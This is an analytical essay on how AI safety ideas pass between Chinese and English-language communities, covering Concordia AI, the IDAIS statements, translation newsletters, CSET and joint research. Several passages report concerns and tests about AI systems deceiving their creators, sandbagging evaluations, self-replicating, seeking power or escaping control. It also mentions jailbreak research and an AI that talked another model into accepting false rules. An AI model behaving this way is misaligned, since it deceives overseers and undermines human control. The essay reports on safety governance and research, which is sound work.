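Nick Corvino, a writer quoted in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), thinks independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Foreign non-profits can't easily fund these researchers. A non-profit must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and the money for a temporary project has to pass through the partner's bank account.

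Brian Tse, Concordia's founder and chief executive, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he began working on AI safety, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian TSE* (2025). Kwan Yee Ng, a senior programme manager, handles Concordia's work with the United Nations, the global AI summits and unofficial dialogues between countries. Other staff specialise in technical safety, governance or research on China.

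Concordia brings foreign work into Chinese mainly by inviting the people who did it. In June 2023 it co-hosted a day of talks called AI安全与对齐 ("AI safety and alignment") at the Beijing Academy of AI's annual conference. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Chinese researchers to contribute to alignment, and Geoffrey Hinton explained why superintelligence might come sooner than he used to think. Among the Chinese speakers, Huang Tiejun, then head of the academy, argued that people knew far too little about building safe AI to treat the discussion as closed.

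The forum moved to the World AI Conference in Shanghai the following year. According to Concordia AI (2024), Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, presented its interim edition there. The speakers disagreed in ways that a summary might leave out. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University wanted 10% of AI research and development to go to safety, while Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported one third. The law professor Zhang Linghan criticised regulating AI by level of risk and said China was following a strategy based on values instead. Chris Meserole, who ran the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asked for a shared vocabulary so that terms such as "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) would mean the same thing to everyone.

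A forum like this can leave little record in Chinese. Concordia put recordings of all the 2024 speeches on YouTube, which China blocks. After the 2025 forum, it posted a brief Chinese summary on its WeChat account and promised a full report, with video, on its English-language Substack. People who missed the forum might therefore have learned less about it in Chinese than in English. Bengio took part again in 2026, and was joined by Xue Lan of Tsinghua and the United Nations technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill. They discussed models anyone can download, AI that improves itself, and global governance.

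Concordia takes no government money but has contact with officials. A deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai city government opened the 2024 forum, and Concordia often partners with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed institute.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is original work. It tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that Concordia built it because companies test their own models in different ways and one-off tests by outsiders don't show whether the risks are growing. Concordia's report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stalled. Concordia launched a second version of the platform on 19 July 2026.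 By August it was reporting that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Concordia made the measurements itself, but Western laboratories had already been testing for the same four dangers, so Chinese readers of the results also learn a largely foreign list of priorities. Concordia's English newsletter and reports carry ideas from China to English readers.

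### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Bengio, Ya-Qin Zhang, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened the first dialogue at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit based outside China, hosts the series with local partners. Its partners in Shanghai were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. China's rules on foreign non-profits may be one reason for having Chinese hosts, though any organiser would want local partners.

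The lists of signatories that IDAIS publishes give a fair idea of who takes part.

| Meeting | Signatories | Working mainly in China | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | Joint action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | Red lines that AI systems must not cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | AI safety as a global public good |
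| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | AI systems that deceive people and escape control |

Most of the signatories are professors or heads of institutes, but some work for companies or advise the state. Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing. Two specialists from the state research academy CAICT and a co-founder of the start-up StepFun signed in Shanghai. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has signed three times. Nobody listed as working for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent has signed any of the four.

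A signature doesn't always mean that the signatory attended in person. IDAIS names Hinton among the scientists at the Beijing meeting of March 2024, but Concordia believed that he first visited China in July 2025, so he may have joined by video.

The meetings follow much the same pattern. In Beijing, the scientists discussed technical risks and possible regulation on the first day and agreed on a statement by the end of it. On the second day they presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads. In Venice, the group based its statement on the first day's sessions on early warning signs, safety institutes and verification, then took it to policymakers including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' account of a private conversation.

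### One statement in two languages

IDAIS publishes each statement in English and Chinese but doesn't publish the drafts, so outsiders can't be sure which version was written first. The sentences it displays at the top of each statement offer some clues.

The Chinese version of the Oxford text follows the English almost phrase by phrase. It reads like a translation because it is one very long sentence with several descriptions stacked in front of their nouns.

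**Beijing.** The English sentence says that humanity needs to "coordinate" to avert a catastrophe, as it did in the Cold War, but the Chinese uses 合作, "cooperate". The earlier Oxford text used 协调, which is closer to "coordinate". The difference is small, but hostile states can coordinate by each accepting the same limit, whereas 合作, a word Chinese diplomats favour, suggests working together.

**Venice.** Both versions say that AI safety is a global public good because the risks are global. The Chinese phrase 全球公共产品 would sound familiar to officials, but it is easy to confuse with Premier Li Qiang's statement in July 2025 that AI itself should be an international public good, which is about sharing the technology rather than preventing harm from it.

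**Shanghai.** The two displayed lines are not translations of each other. The English line warns that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. The Chinese line reads 确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,以保障人类福祉, or "ensuring the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems, to safeguard human wellbeing". The Chinese line starts with a dash and looks like a subtitle, so the difference may only be an accident of page design. Still, a reader who glanced at the page would see a warning in English and a goal in Chinese.

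### Which concepts arrived this way?

People in China were already discussing the risk of losing control of AI before IDAIS. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, warned of it in a speech in May 2023, five months before the Oxford meeting. That August, a group of Chinese legal scholars published a draft AI law that would have required developers to have safeguards for keeping the riskiest systems controllable. 红线 ("red line") was also an old term in Chinese politics, used for example for the minimum area of farmland the country must keep.

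The Beijing meeting added a specific list of AI systems that its signatories wanted to prohibit: those that can copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators without human approval, and those that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Later statements built on the list. The Venice text, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* carries in English, would require developers to show their own country's authorities that their systems won't cross lines such as those drawn in Beijing. The Shanghai signatories asked for red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards.

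The treatment of deception changed most, from one item on the list in the Beijing statement to the main subject of the Shanghai one. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a report on that year's World AI Conference, pointed out that earlier IDAIS statements had mostly placed the risks in the future, while the Shanghai statement said that some existing systems already showed deceptive behaviour.

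Within days of the Shanghai meeting, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia released a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. It sets red lines, with early warning indicators below them. Its risk areas match the Beijing list quite closely.

| Beijing statement, March 2024 | Shanghai framework, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Copying itself | Self-replication |
| Improving itself | Uncontrolled AI research and development by AI |
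| Deceiving its creators | Strategic deception and scheming |
| Helping to build weapons of mass destruction | Biological and chemical risks |
| Carrying out cyberattacks | Cyber offence |
| Seeking power | No separate area |
| Not on the list | Persuasion and manipulation; collusion |

The laboratory's researchers then tested 18 models against the framework. This went well beyond translation, because it turned a sentence signed by two dozen people into something engineers could measure. But the match doesn't prove that the framework was based on the statement. Concordia says the framework resembles those of foreign AI developers, which cover many of the same dangers, so the framework and the statement may both draw on the same Western sources. The people behind the two documents also overlap, since Tse and two researchers from the laboratory had just signed the Shanghai statement.

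IDAIS planned a fifth meeting for early 2026, but no statement from one seems to have followed. The Safe AI Forum held an exchange with scholars at Fudan University in March 2026. It already had contacts there, since Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong of Fudan had both signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) also lists Pan, alongside people from Huawei and Zhejiang University. It came out of a May 2026 meeting where the Singaporean government brought scientists together to discuss priorities for safety research.

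### Official documents in several languages

Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report* at the 2023 summit in Britain. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content. A government could suggest changes through its nominee but could not insist on them. The writers also didn't need every reader to agree with every sentence, so they could report uncertainty at length, whereas an IDAIS statement is only a few paragraphs long.

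Chinese specialists helped to write and advise on the report, which has an official Chinese executive summary. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng* lists Concordia's Ng among the writers of the first edition. The Chinese summary is a better guide to the report's terms than a journalist's version would be, because people who know both the subject and the language worked on the project. However, the summary leaves out the evidence behind the report's conclusions.

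Other people then summarise the summary. On 24 February 2026, eighteen days after Bengio's website announced the new edition, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) introduced it to readers of a Fudan research centre, with the original on WeChat. Liu and Yuan, both research assistants, asked whether people had become safer since the previous edition or faced a more complex situation. Their title refers to a balance between risks and opportunities, while Bengio's announcement describes a report on capabilities, risks and safety and doesn't mention opportunities. This mild shift brings the report closer to the way Chinese officials usually pair development with safety.

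Chinese bodies issue bilingual documents too. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in Chinese and English at the 2025 World AI Conference, contains 13 proposals. They include having countries accept one another's safety tests, more research into how models work, and a system for sharing information about threats. All of these would be familiar to foreign specialists. But the organisers published the plan in the conference's name rather than the central government's, and Concordia found it unclear who would carry it out.

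### Compared with the technology media

Technology media can summarise an essay overnight, whereas IDAIS meetings were four to ten months apart. The international report comes out once a year, with shorter updates in between. The second update to the 2025 edition, published that November as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), covered how companies and governments try to manage the risks. A reader who relied only on these meetings and reports would have heard about *AI 2027* late or not at all.

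The meetings pass on ideas more faithfully, though partly because they avoid contentious material. No editor can secretly cut a passage from a statement that thirty people have signed. But a passage like Amodei's on the Chinese Communist Party would never get into the draft, since the Chinese signatories couldn't accept it. None of IDAIS's summaries of its four statements blames a particular country. The statements resemble AI Era's timeline of *AI 2027* in this respect, but unlike the timeline, they keep the remedy of agreements between states.

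The audiences of the meetings and the technology media hardly overlap. The meetings directly reach a few dozen people, far fewer than read the technology media, but some of them are people a newsletter might not reach. In July 2025 Hinton, Yao and two former American technology executives met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology.

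Even then, the public learns very little about what they discussed. In the official account of the second meeting, Hinton makes only the general points that AI brings several safety risks and must stay under human control. Concordia reasonably guesses that he discussed loss of control in more detail, as he had in his public speeches. Still, a general reader may learn less from a newspaper's account of a private talk with a minister than from AI Era's excited summary of an essay.

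The meetings also depend on very few people. The four IDAIS statements carry 106 signatures from only 58 people. Six people signed all four: Bengio, Russell, Yao, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI, and Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum. Of the six, only Yao works in China. At least ten people on the programme of Concordia's 2024 forum, including Tse, have signed an IDAIS statement. Much of this exchange would probably stop for a while if Yao retired or Concordia lost its funding, whereas rivals would take over AI Era's readers if it closed.

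### Does a small circle mainly talk to itself?

Some people think this activity gives foreigners a false impression. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a post whose author writes as a Chinese insider, describes the online safety forums in China as mostly expatriates and people living abroad, who write in English and repeat or translate Western ideas. The author considered Concordia the only significant group and thought it was merely trying to recruit others. The author also thought Chinese scientists had learned which phrases foreign journals and colleagues like to hear. On this view, professors sign statements about human extinction out of politeness, and their signatures are not evidence of what Chinese intellectuals believe.

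The criticism of Concordia is out of date, since it now tests models as well as recruiting people. The objection that Chinese scientists may only be agreeing out of politeness is harder to answer, because people are likely to be polite in a closed meeting with famous foreigners. Their statements to Chinese audiences are better evidence, and some of them do say the same things at home.

Concordia says the circle of people discussing AI safety in China keeps widening. It counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at the 2025 World AI Conference, about the same as the 15 the year before. The speakers are better evidence, because two of those who warned about AI risks had not signed an IDAIS statement. Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April and had no public record on AI safety, warned that AI in charge of its own training could go beyond human prediction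 and control. The head of CAICT warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

The Carnegie Endowment offers a different defence by suggesting that such subjects may start with a small circle. It traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a few scientists in the late 2010s. When prominent Chinese figures joined the British summit and signed an American statement on extinction risk in 2023, the subject became respectable as a possible policy priority in China. If that is right, the meetings mattered more for showing Chinese officials that serious people held these ideas than for passing the ideas on.

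By late 2026 the language of existential risk had reached places that no foreign organiser controls. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk so far in such an authoritative publication. Sheehan also spoke at Concordia's 2024 forum, so English readers were hearing about the circle's success from someone who had taken part in it, though his involvement doesn't change what *Qiushi* published.

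As interest grows, the topics people discuss can also change. Asked about the 2026 World AI Conference, Tse told Sixth Tone that he was hearing more in China about cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure, especially against the most advanced models. Those dangers are real, but they have more to do with security than with the loss of control that Hinton had come to Shanghai to discuss.

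## How does Chinese writing on AI safety reach English readers?

Chinese writing on AI safety reaches English readers mainly through a few newsletters, most of them run by one or two people, and through American university centres that translate official documents. AI Era and Synced race to publish Western essays first, but these newsletters and centres do not compete on speed. What appears in English therefore depends heavily on the interests of a few people, and sometimes on what a friend happens to send them.

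### The newsletters

Jeffrey Ding started the newsletter *ChinAI* in 2018 as a graduate student at Oxford, and still writes it as an assistant professor at George Washington University. According to ChinAI's description, he is betting that the people who know most about Chinese AI are Chinese people writing in Chinese, so he translates government documents, think-tank papers, journalism and posts from personal accounts. Every couple of months he lists candidates and readers vote on what he should translate next. All issues are free, though hundreds of subscribers choose to pay.

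By early June 2026, Ding's newsletter had reached issue 361. Judging by their titles, only one of the twelve issues since the start of March was mainly about AI safety. Others dealt with DeepSeek, computing capacity and surveillance in universities. The one readers liked most was about what Ding called Anthropic's "dogma" on competition with China.

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, has a much narrower subject. In the first issue, in 2023, Concordia AI said it would focus on China's role in reducing AI risks, particularly extreme risks from the most advanced models. The newsletter summarises more than it translates. A typical item gives the background to a speech or document, summarises its contents and ends with a paragraph on the implications. Items often link to both Chinese and English versions. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI's Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad were producing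 a brief every two or three weeks, and number 31 came out on 29 October. The newsletter's Substack page showed "over 1,000 subscribers" in April 2026.

Concordia also publishes long reports called *State of AI Safety in China*. The first, from October 2023, was about 160 pages long and was meant to correct foreigners' limited understanding of the subject, according to the summary in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. In the second, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) and identified 11 research groups behind a large share of them. The 2026 edition came out in July with an interactive website.

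ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's newsletter and podcast, is much bigger. According to ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review*, it published over 150 editions in 2025 and ended the year with 65,000 subscribers, 60% more than a year earlier. One Zhihu thread about *AI 2027* had drawn more than twice as many views as ChinaTalk had subscribers. Schneider accepts only unconditional funding, which has limited hiring but lets the staff choose their own subjects.

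Those subjects rarely include catastrophe. *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025), from ChinaTalk, covers new models, chips, robots, government policy and whether Chinese leaders believe in AGI. ChinaTalk mostly publishes reporting and interviews, but it also translates. In November 2024, two months before the R1 model made DeepSeek famous, ChinaTalk published an English translation of an interview that DeepSeek's chief executive had given to the Chinese outlet 36Kr.

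Several smaller newsletters do similar work. The China AI Bulletin appears every two weeks and covers government filings and technical standards. Logogram published *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which discusses and challenges the speeches and papers of three senior scientists, adding context that a plain translation of the speeches would lack. One of them, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of neural networks while machines were still rudimentary. The article points out that Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells protection for AI systems. Another, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, advocates building AI that is safe by design. According to the article, the paper Zhou seemed to have in mind describes a fairly standard training method.

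### Who translates the official documents?

Georgetown University's CSET translates whole documents. An outside agency translated CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a draft standard on training data, and CSET's translation manager edited the translation, which links to an archived copy of the Chinese original. CSET's translations are careful, but some appear very late, as the dates in its *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) show.

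| Chinese document | Published | Translated | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical document on basic safety requirements | February 2024 | April 2024 | 5 weeks |
| Draft standard on basic safety requirements | May 2024 | December 2024 | Over 6 months |
| Guidelines for setting AI standards | July 2024 | October 2025 | 15 months |
| Draft standard on data labelling | April 2024 | October 2025 | Almost 19 months |
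| Draft standard on training data | April 2024 | November 2025 | 19 months |

CSET translated drafts of China's standards on data labelling and training data because it could find no public copy of either final text. China had finalised both standards in April 2025, so the drafts were out of date before English readers saw them. CSET reports that China's standards body now often withholds new safety standards for months.

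CSET is still translating Chinese documents, and released an English version of a plan for AI in education on 13 July 2026. But a single newsletter writer can be quicker. In May 2026, Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* introduced readers to a draft that China had already replaced with final rules in April. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes a full unofficial translation of the final rules.

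Stanford University's DigiChina has published translations since 2017, with major funding from the Ford Foundation. In 2026 it published a forum on the World AI Conference, but it now seems to analyse more than it translates. The last issue of its newsletter with a translation in its title came out in April 2023 and covered China's draft rules on generative AI. In June 2026 the newest item on DigiChina's home page was an analysis from December 2025.

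### Zhao Tingyang on superintelligence

In 2018, Ding devoted *ChinAI Newsletter #14* to a long essay by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang. Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend passed the essay on. He asked a professor of political philosophy about Zhao's standing in China, and she said Zhao was very influential.

Zhao begins with four nearer-term worries: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, people becoming estranged from one another, and AI weapons. He then treats superintelligence as an existential risk and asks under what conditions people could live with it safely. One condition is almost unlimited energy, for instance from extremely efficient solar power, so that people and machines don't need to compete for resources. Another is a kind of bomb inside the system that destroys it if it tries to change its own programming.

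Zhao also wants a new political order that includes the whole world and treats nobody as an outsider. He calls it *tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven"), a term from ancient Chinese thought.

In his headline, Ding asked whether Zhao was "the Bostrom of China". The comparison helps English readers know what sort of essay to expect, but it also makes Zhao sound like a local version of Bostrom. The self-destruct device would fit easily into a Western discussion of control, and the signatories of the 2024 Beijing statement also wanted to stop AI from improving itself without permission. Ding's summary has only one sentence on *tianxia*, which is Zhao's own contribution. The full translation was in a Google document, where readers could comment on the wording.

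### A report from a state research academy

In *ChinAI #343*, Ding translated the first half of a 2025 report on governing AI 安全 by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which also tests AI models. ChinAI's readers had voted overwhelmingly for the report, though Ding had hoped for an article called "The People who Resist AI".

Some of the material Ding translated came from outside China. The report, whose four authors have affiliations that include two ministries, cites German research on jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), an international list of weaknesses in language models and Stanford's *AI Index*. It also describes a game of Chinese chess in which DeepSeek persuaded ChatGPT that the rules had changed, made a series of illegal moves and won. Ding thinks the game was ordinary chess, because a chess YouTuber had covered such a match.

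Ding's notes are often as useful as the translation. The report warns that people can set up KawaiiGPT, a hacking tool, in under five minutes, but Ding links to an analysis that found the tool technically unimpressive. He also follows what happens after an announcement. When CAICT launched its safety benchmark in April 2024, the tests included whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. Its update for the first quarter of 2025 gave results only for hallucinations, false statements that models make up. A reader who had seen only the launch would think CAICT was regularly publishing results on power-seeking.

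Coverage of a different CAICT report, from November 2025, shows how much depends on who summarises it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* highlighted the report's ranking of risks, in which CAICT gave loss of control a medium-low priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely soon, and the technology immature. Concordia was also surprised that the report never discussed biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. ChinAI did not cover a CAICT report from the same month until March 2026, after readers voted for an item on the academy's next round of tests.

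### Wang Huanchao's case against value alignment

Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the Tencent Research Institute, used to defend the idea of value alignment, but in a 2026 article he called it a pseudo-concept. Zilan Qian posted an English version on her Substack newsletter because she didn't think the article should exist only on the Chinese internet. AI translated the text, and Qian added six notes. A reader then had to ask her for a link to the original.

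Wang argues that engineers can't copy human values into a machine because there is no stable set of values to copy. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that ultimate values such as liberty, equality and security conflict and can't be measured on one scale. Companies reduce those conflicts to scores when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Anthropic turns them into rules when it writes a "constitution" of principles for its models.

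Wang also denies that anyone can speak for humanity. He argues that a few private companies on the American West Coast decide what "fair" or "harmless" should mean, and that the people they claim to represent know almost nothing about it. He calls this "value ghostwriting".

Finally, he argues that alignment works in both directions. AI systems learn human values but also change them, because one system can talk with hundreds of millions of people and gradually alter what they consider good writing or a suitable answer.

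Wang concludes that much of today's work is "alignment theatre", which reduces people's anxiety about AI but not the danger. He would replace it with deliberation, in which the people affected keep discussing what AI should do. Companies would disclose who drafted their statements of values, who took part, how they settle conflicts and what they spend on alignment. Social scientists, educators and psychologists would lead research on how AI changes people.

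These arguments are stronger against *value* alignment than against the simpler aim of making a system do what its user intends. AI's influence on its users is, if anything, a reason to care more about how companies train it. The complaint about ghostwriting is harder to answer because it would still apply if the engineering worked perfectly.

The article's evidence is weak. Wang gives exact figures for such things as how much alignment training harms a model's abilities and how far users' opinions converge. He attributes them to well-known universities but gives no titles or authors, so readers can't easily check them. Qian doesn't check them in her notes, and she says she doesn't work in the field and can't judge how fair the criticism is.

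She agrees with Wang that humanity isn't a single subject and that influence runs both ways. But she thinks he is too harsh on alignment researchers, whose work she would like to believe is real and important. She also doubts that governments should deal only with risks they can already observe, because policy takes time and AI develops quickly. She suggests that Wang's worry about the resources alignment takes may be particularly Chinese, because Chinese laboratories have much less computing power to spare.

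The writer of another newsletter, Silicon Ranch, published a reply, and also commented under Qian's post. The comment agreed that Wang had found some legitimate frustrations but said Wang couldn't offer a better solution. That is a little unfair, since disclosure would be an improvement whatever else happened. But deliberation can only settle what a model ought to do, and getting the model to do it is an alignment problem.

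Ding had earlier covered a report from Wang's institute in *ChinAI #254*. The report was on the security and ethics of large models, and it also discussed value alignment. Together, Ding and Qian have given English readers more than one view from Tencent.

### A Chinese study at second hand

Many people learn about Chinese research from a summary of an English paper. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an English report on tests based on the lab's risk framework. Within days, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in issue 422 of his widely read newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2025). He reduced about 100 pages to a dozen or so paragraphs and wrote in the headline that China cares about the same safety risks "as us".

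Clark's summary is careful on details. He reports, for example, that no model could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, while the leading models beat human experts at finding errors in biological laboratory protocols. He leaves out two experiments, on lying under pressure and on deliberately underperforming in tests, saying he thought they were poorly designed.

He also leaves out the laboratory's overall conclusion, this time without saying so. The paper sorts results into green, yellow and red zones, and according to its abstract, every recent model was in the green or yellow zone and none had crossed a red line. Clark instead opens by saying that models pose some real risk of helping people build weapons and are starting to show more frightening abilities. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader of the newsletter would probably come away more worried than a reader of the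 abstract.

Clark was struck most by how familiar the paper seemed. The risks it covered matched those in American companies' safety reports almost one for one, which he found reassuring. He also noticed that the laboratory hadn't tested whether models follow Party doctrine, which many Chinese companies do test.

The match is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks, because some of it came from Chinese researchers reading Western work. As Clark mentions, the researchers borrowed one experimental setup from Anthropic and Redwood Research, an American safety group. Concordia helped develop the framework behind the tests and has said that it resembles those of foreign developers. It is still good news that a large state-backed laboratory took these risks seriously enough to test for them, though Clark's headline generalized from that one laboratory to China.

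### Do English readers see too much concern about catastrophe?

A proper test would measure how much of a random sample of Chinese writing on AI safety concerns catastrophic risk, then compare the result with what appears in English. Without that measurement, the best baseline is what Chinese institutions and people who know them well say about those institutions' priorities.

Descriptions of Chinese AI safety work from 2025 presented catastrophic risk as a fairly low priority. CAICT said in its November report that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the Party's attention to risky content as unwavering, and concern about AI and weapons of mass destruction as newer. In a 2025 article that Longterm Wiki has preserved, Scott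 Singer and two co-authors called Chinese efforts on catastrophic risk "zygotic", meaning they had barely begun.

Chinese and American researchers also have different habits. The host of The Cognitive Revolution asked a Chinese professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of doom over lunch, or read *AI 2027*. The professor said no to both, called *AI 2027* "too political", and asked whether Americans really did that.

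Concordia's newsletter gives catastrophic risks far more space than they get in China. *AI Safety in China #24* lists six key takeaways. The first five concern chemical weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks or a plan for governing frontier risks, and the last is a legal scholar's proposal that the central government should be able to halt AI that threatens humanity's existence. None is about political content, which takes up much of the national standards. Concordia states its focus openly, but someone who reads only its newsletter could easily assume that it covers the full range of Chinese discussion of AI safety.

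The other sources emphasise different subjects. CSET's translations of the safety standards are mostly about content that the Party finds objectionable, while ChinAI and ChinaTalk mostly cover companies, chips and policy. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) makes safety in China look mainly like censorship. It draws on sample test questions in which even bad publicity abroad counts as a possible threat to national security. Wang's article includes a sceptic who would like the words "superintelligence" and "AGI" removed from public debate.

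So the general English reader, who is much more likely to see ChinaTalk than Concordia's newsletter, probably doesn't overestimate Chinese concern about catastrophe. People who work on alignment may well overestimate it, because they look for Chinese writing on their own subject. Some also follow the broader newsletters, since the community newsletter behind *Recommended by AISafety.com* recommends both ChinAI and ChinaTalk.

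Featuring the Chinese scientists most concerned about AI safety can still give English readers a poor impression of Chinese thinking. Logogram's author picked three scientists who were among the most vocal on safety and had received less Western coverage than some others. One reader replied that Chinese thinking seemed "narrow and shallow" if these were the people with the most relevant thoughts.

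In September 2026, Concordia reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to AI's biological risks, and by November *Qiushi* was publishing warnings about threats to human survival. Emphasizing such risks was unusual in 2023 but is now closer to official language.

### How far do they rely on Concordia?

English readers rely heavily on Concordia for news about AI safety in China. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, gives four examples of people and groups who engage deeply with China's domestic AI governance: Matt Sheehan, Ding, Concordia and "the ChinaTalk ecosystem". Of these, only Concordia concentrates on safety.

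Concordia's influence is larger than its subscriber count suggests, because its work also appears under other names. DigiChina published the English version of the 2023 draft AI law, but Concordia led the translation. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) introduces the field in China as much more advanced than people generally appreciate, and both guests are from Concordia. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* presents an interview with Concordia's Brian Tse as one of the most thorough overviews available anywhere. Someone who followed all three and read Clark on the Shanghai tests might count Concordia as four separate sources.

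Concordia also takes part in much of what it reports. The first issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered its own forum in Beijing. *AI Safety in China #4* reported on an international meeting and listed Concordia among the Chinese organisations there. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), which covered the Paris AI summit, came out late partly because Concordia had been busy at the summit. Taking part gives Concordia's writers access and knowledge that outsiders lack, but also a reason to think that forums and summits matter.

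Concordia reports facts that weaken its own case, which an organisation that only wanted to impress foreigners would have left out. Besides CAICT's low ranking of loss of control, it noted in issue 24 that a report on threats to human survival, written for China's main internet conference, was barely mentioned in the conference's official accounts. Concordia also concluded that experts, not political leaders, were still driving the discussion, and told readers that a comprehensive AI law wasn't an urgent priority for the legislature.

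Concordia's ties to AI companies call for more caution. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a way to manage the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Five of the contributors work for Concordia and three for Z.AI, formerly called Zhipu, which releases such models. Two months earlier, Concordia's newsletter had covered the staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and the question of whether it was safe for China to give away its best models. The framework names its contributors and their employers, but English readers still need a second source on whether Z.AI's releases are safe, and few of the other newsletters regularly cover the question.

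## How much passes directly, through citation and joint papers?

Chinese AI researchers read and cite a great deal of American work without a translator, while American researchers cite much less Chinese work. Joint papers are rarer. At NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, about 3% of papers have authors in both countries. Nobody seems to have counted citations between the two countries for alignment alone, so this section uses figures for all of AI or all of science.

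### Joint papers

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often write safety papers with Americans. It stayed ahead until at least 2022, the last year with complete data. China's lead is only among the minority of American safety papers that have a foreign author. A paper with authors in the United States, China and Britain counts once for China and once for Britain, so the countries' shares can add up to more than the share of papers with any foreign author.

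The same paper distinguishes collaboration, in which people pursue a shared goal together, from coordination, in which they agree on a goal and pursue it separately. By these definitions, a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety is closer to coordination, because the scientists sign it and then return to their separate work. A joint paper is better evidence that ideas passed between its authors, because they had to agree on a method and on what the results meant.

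Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could work together fairly safely on shared protocols and on ways to verify what AI developers are doing. Tests of whether a model could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are harder to share because they involve information that governments guard, so the best American evidence on biological risk is unlikely to reach Shanghai in a joint paper. None of the 22 people who wrote this study of cooperation lists an institution in China.

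For AI as a whole, the magazine WIRED counted 141 papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions among the 5,290 at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 (2.7%), and 134 among 4,497 the year before (3.0%). The fall in the share is small enough to be chance. The conference's fact sheet also gives 5,290, as the number of posters (NeurIPS, 2025).

WIRED also looked at which models the researchers used. According to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026), Meta's Llama models were a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and Alibaba's Qwen models were part of more than 60 papers from American authors. These add up to more papers than the two countries wrote jointly, although some papers may belong to both groups. A researcher who experiments on a foreign model needs no translator or co-author to learn something about how its makers trained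 it.

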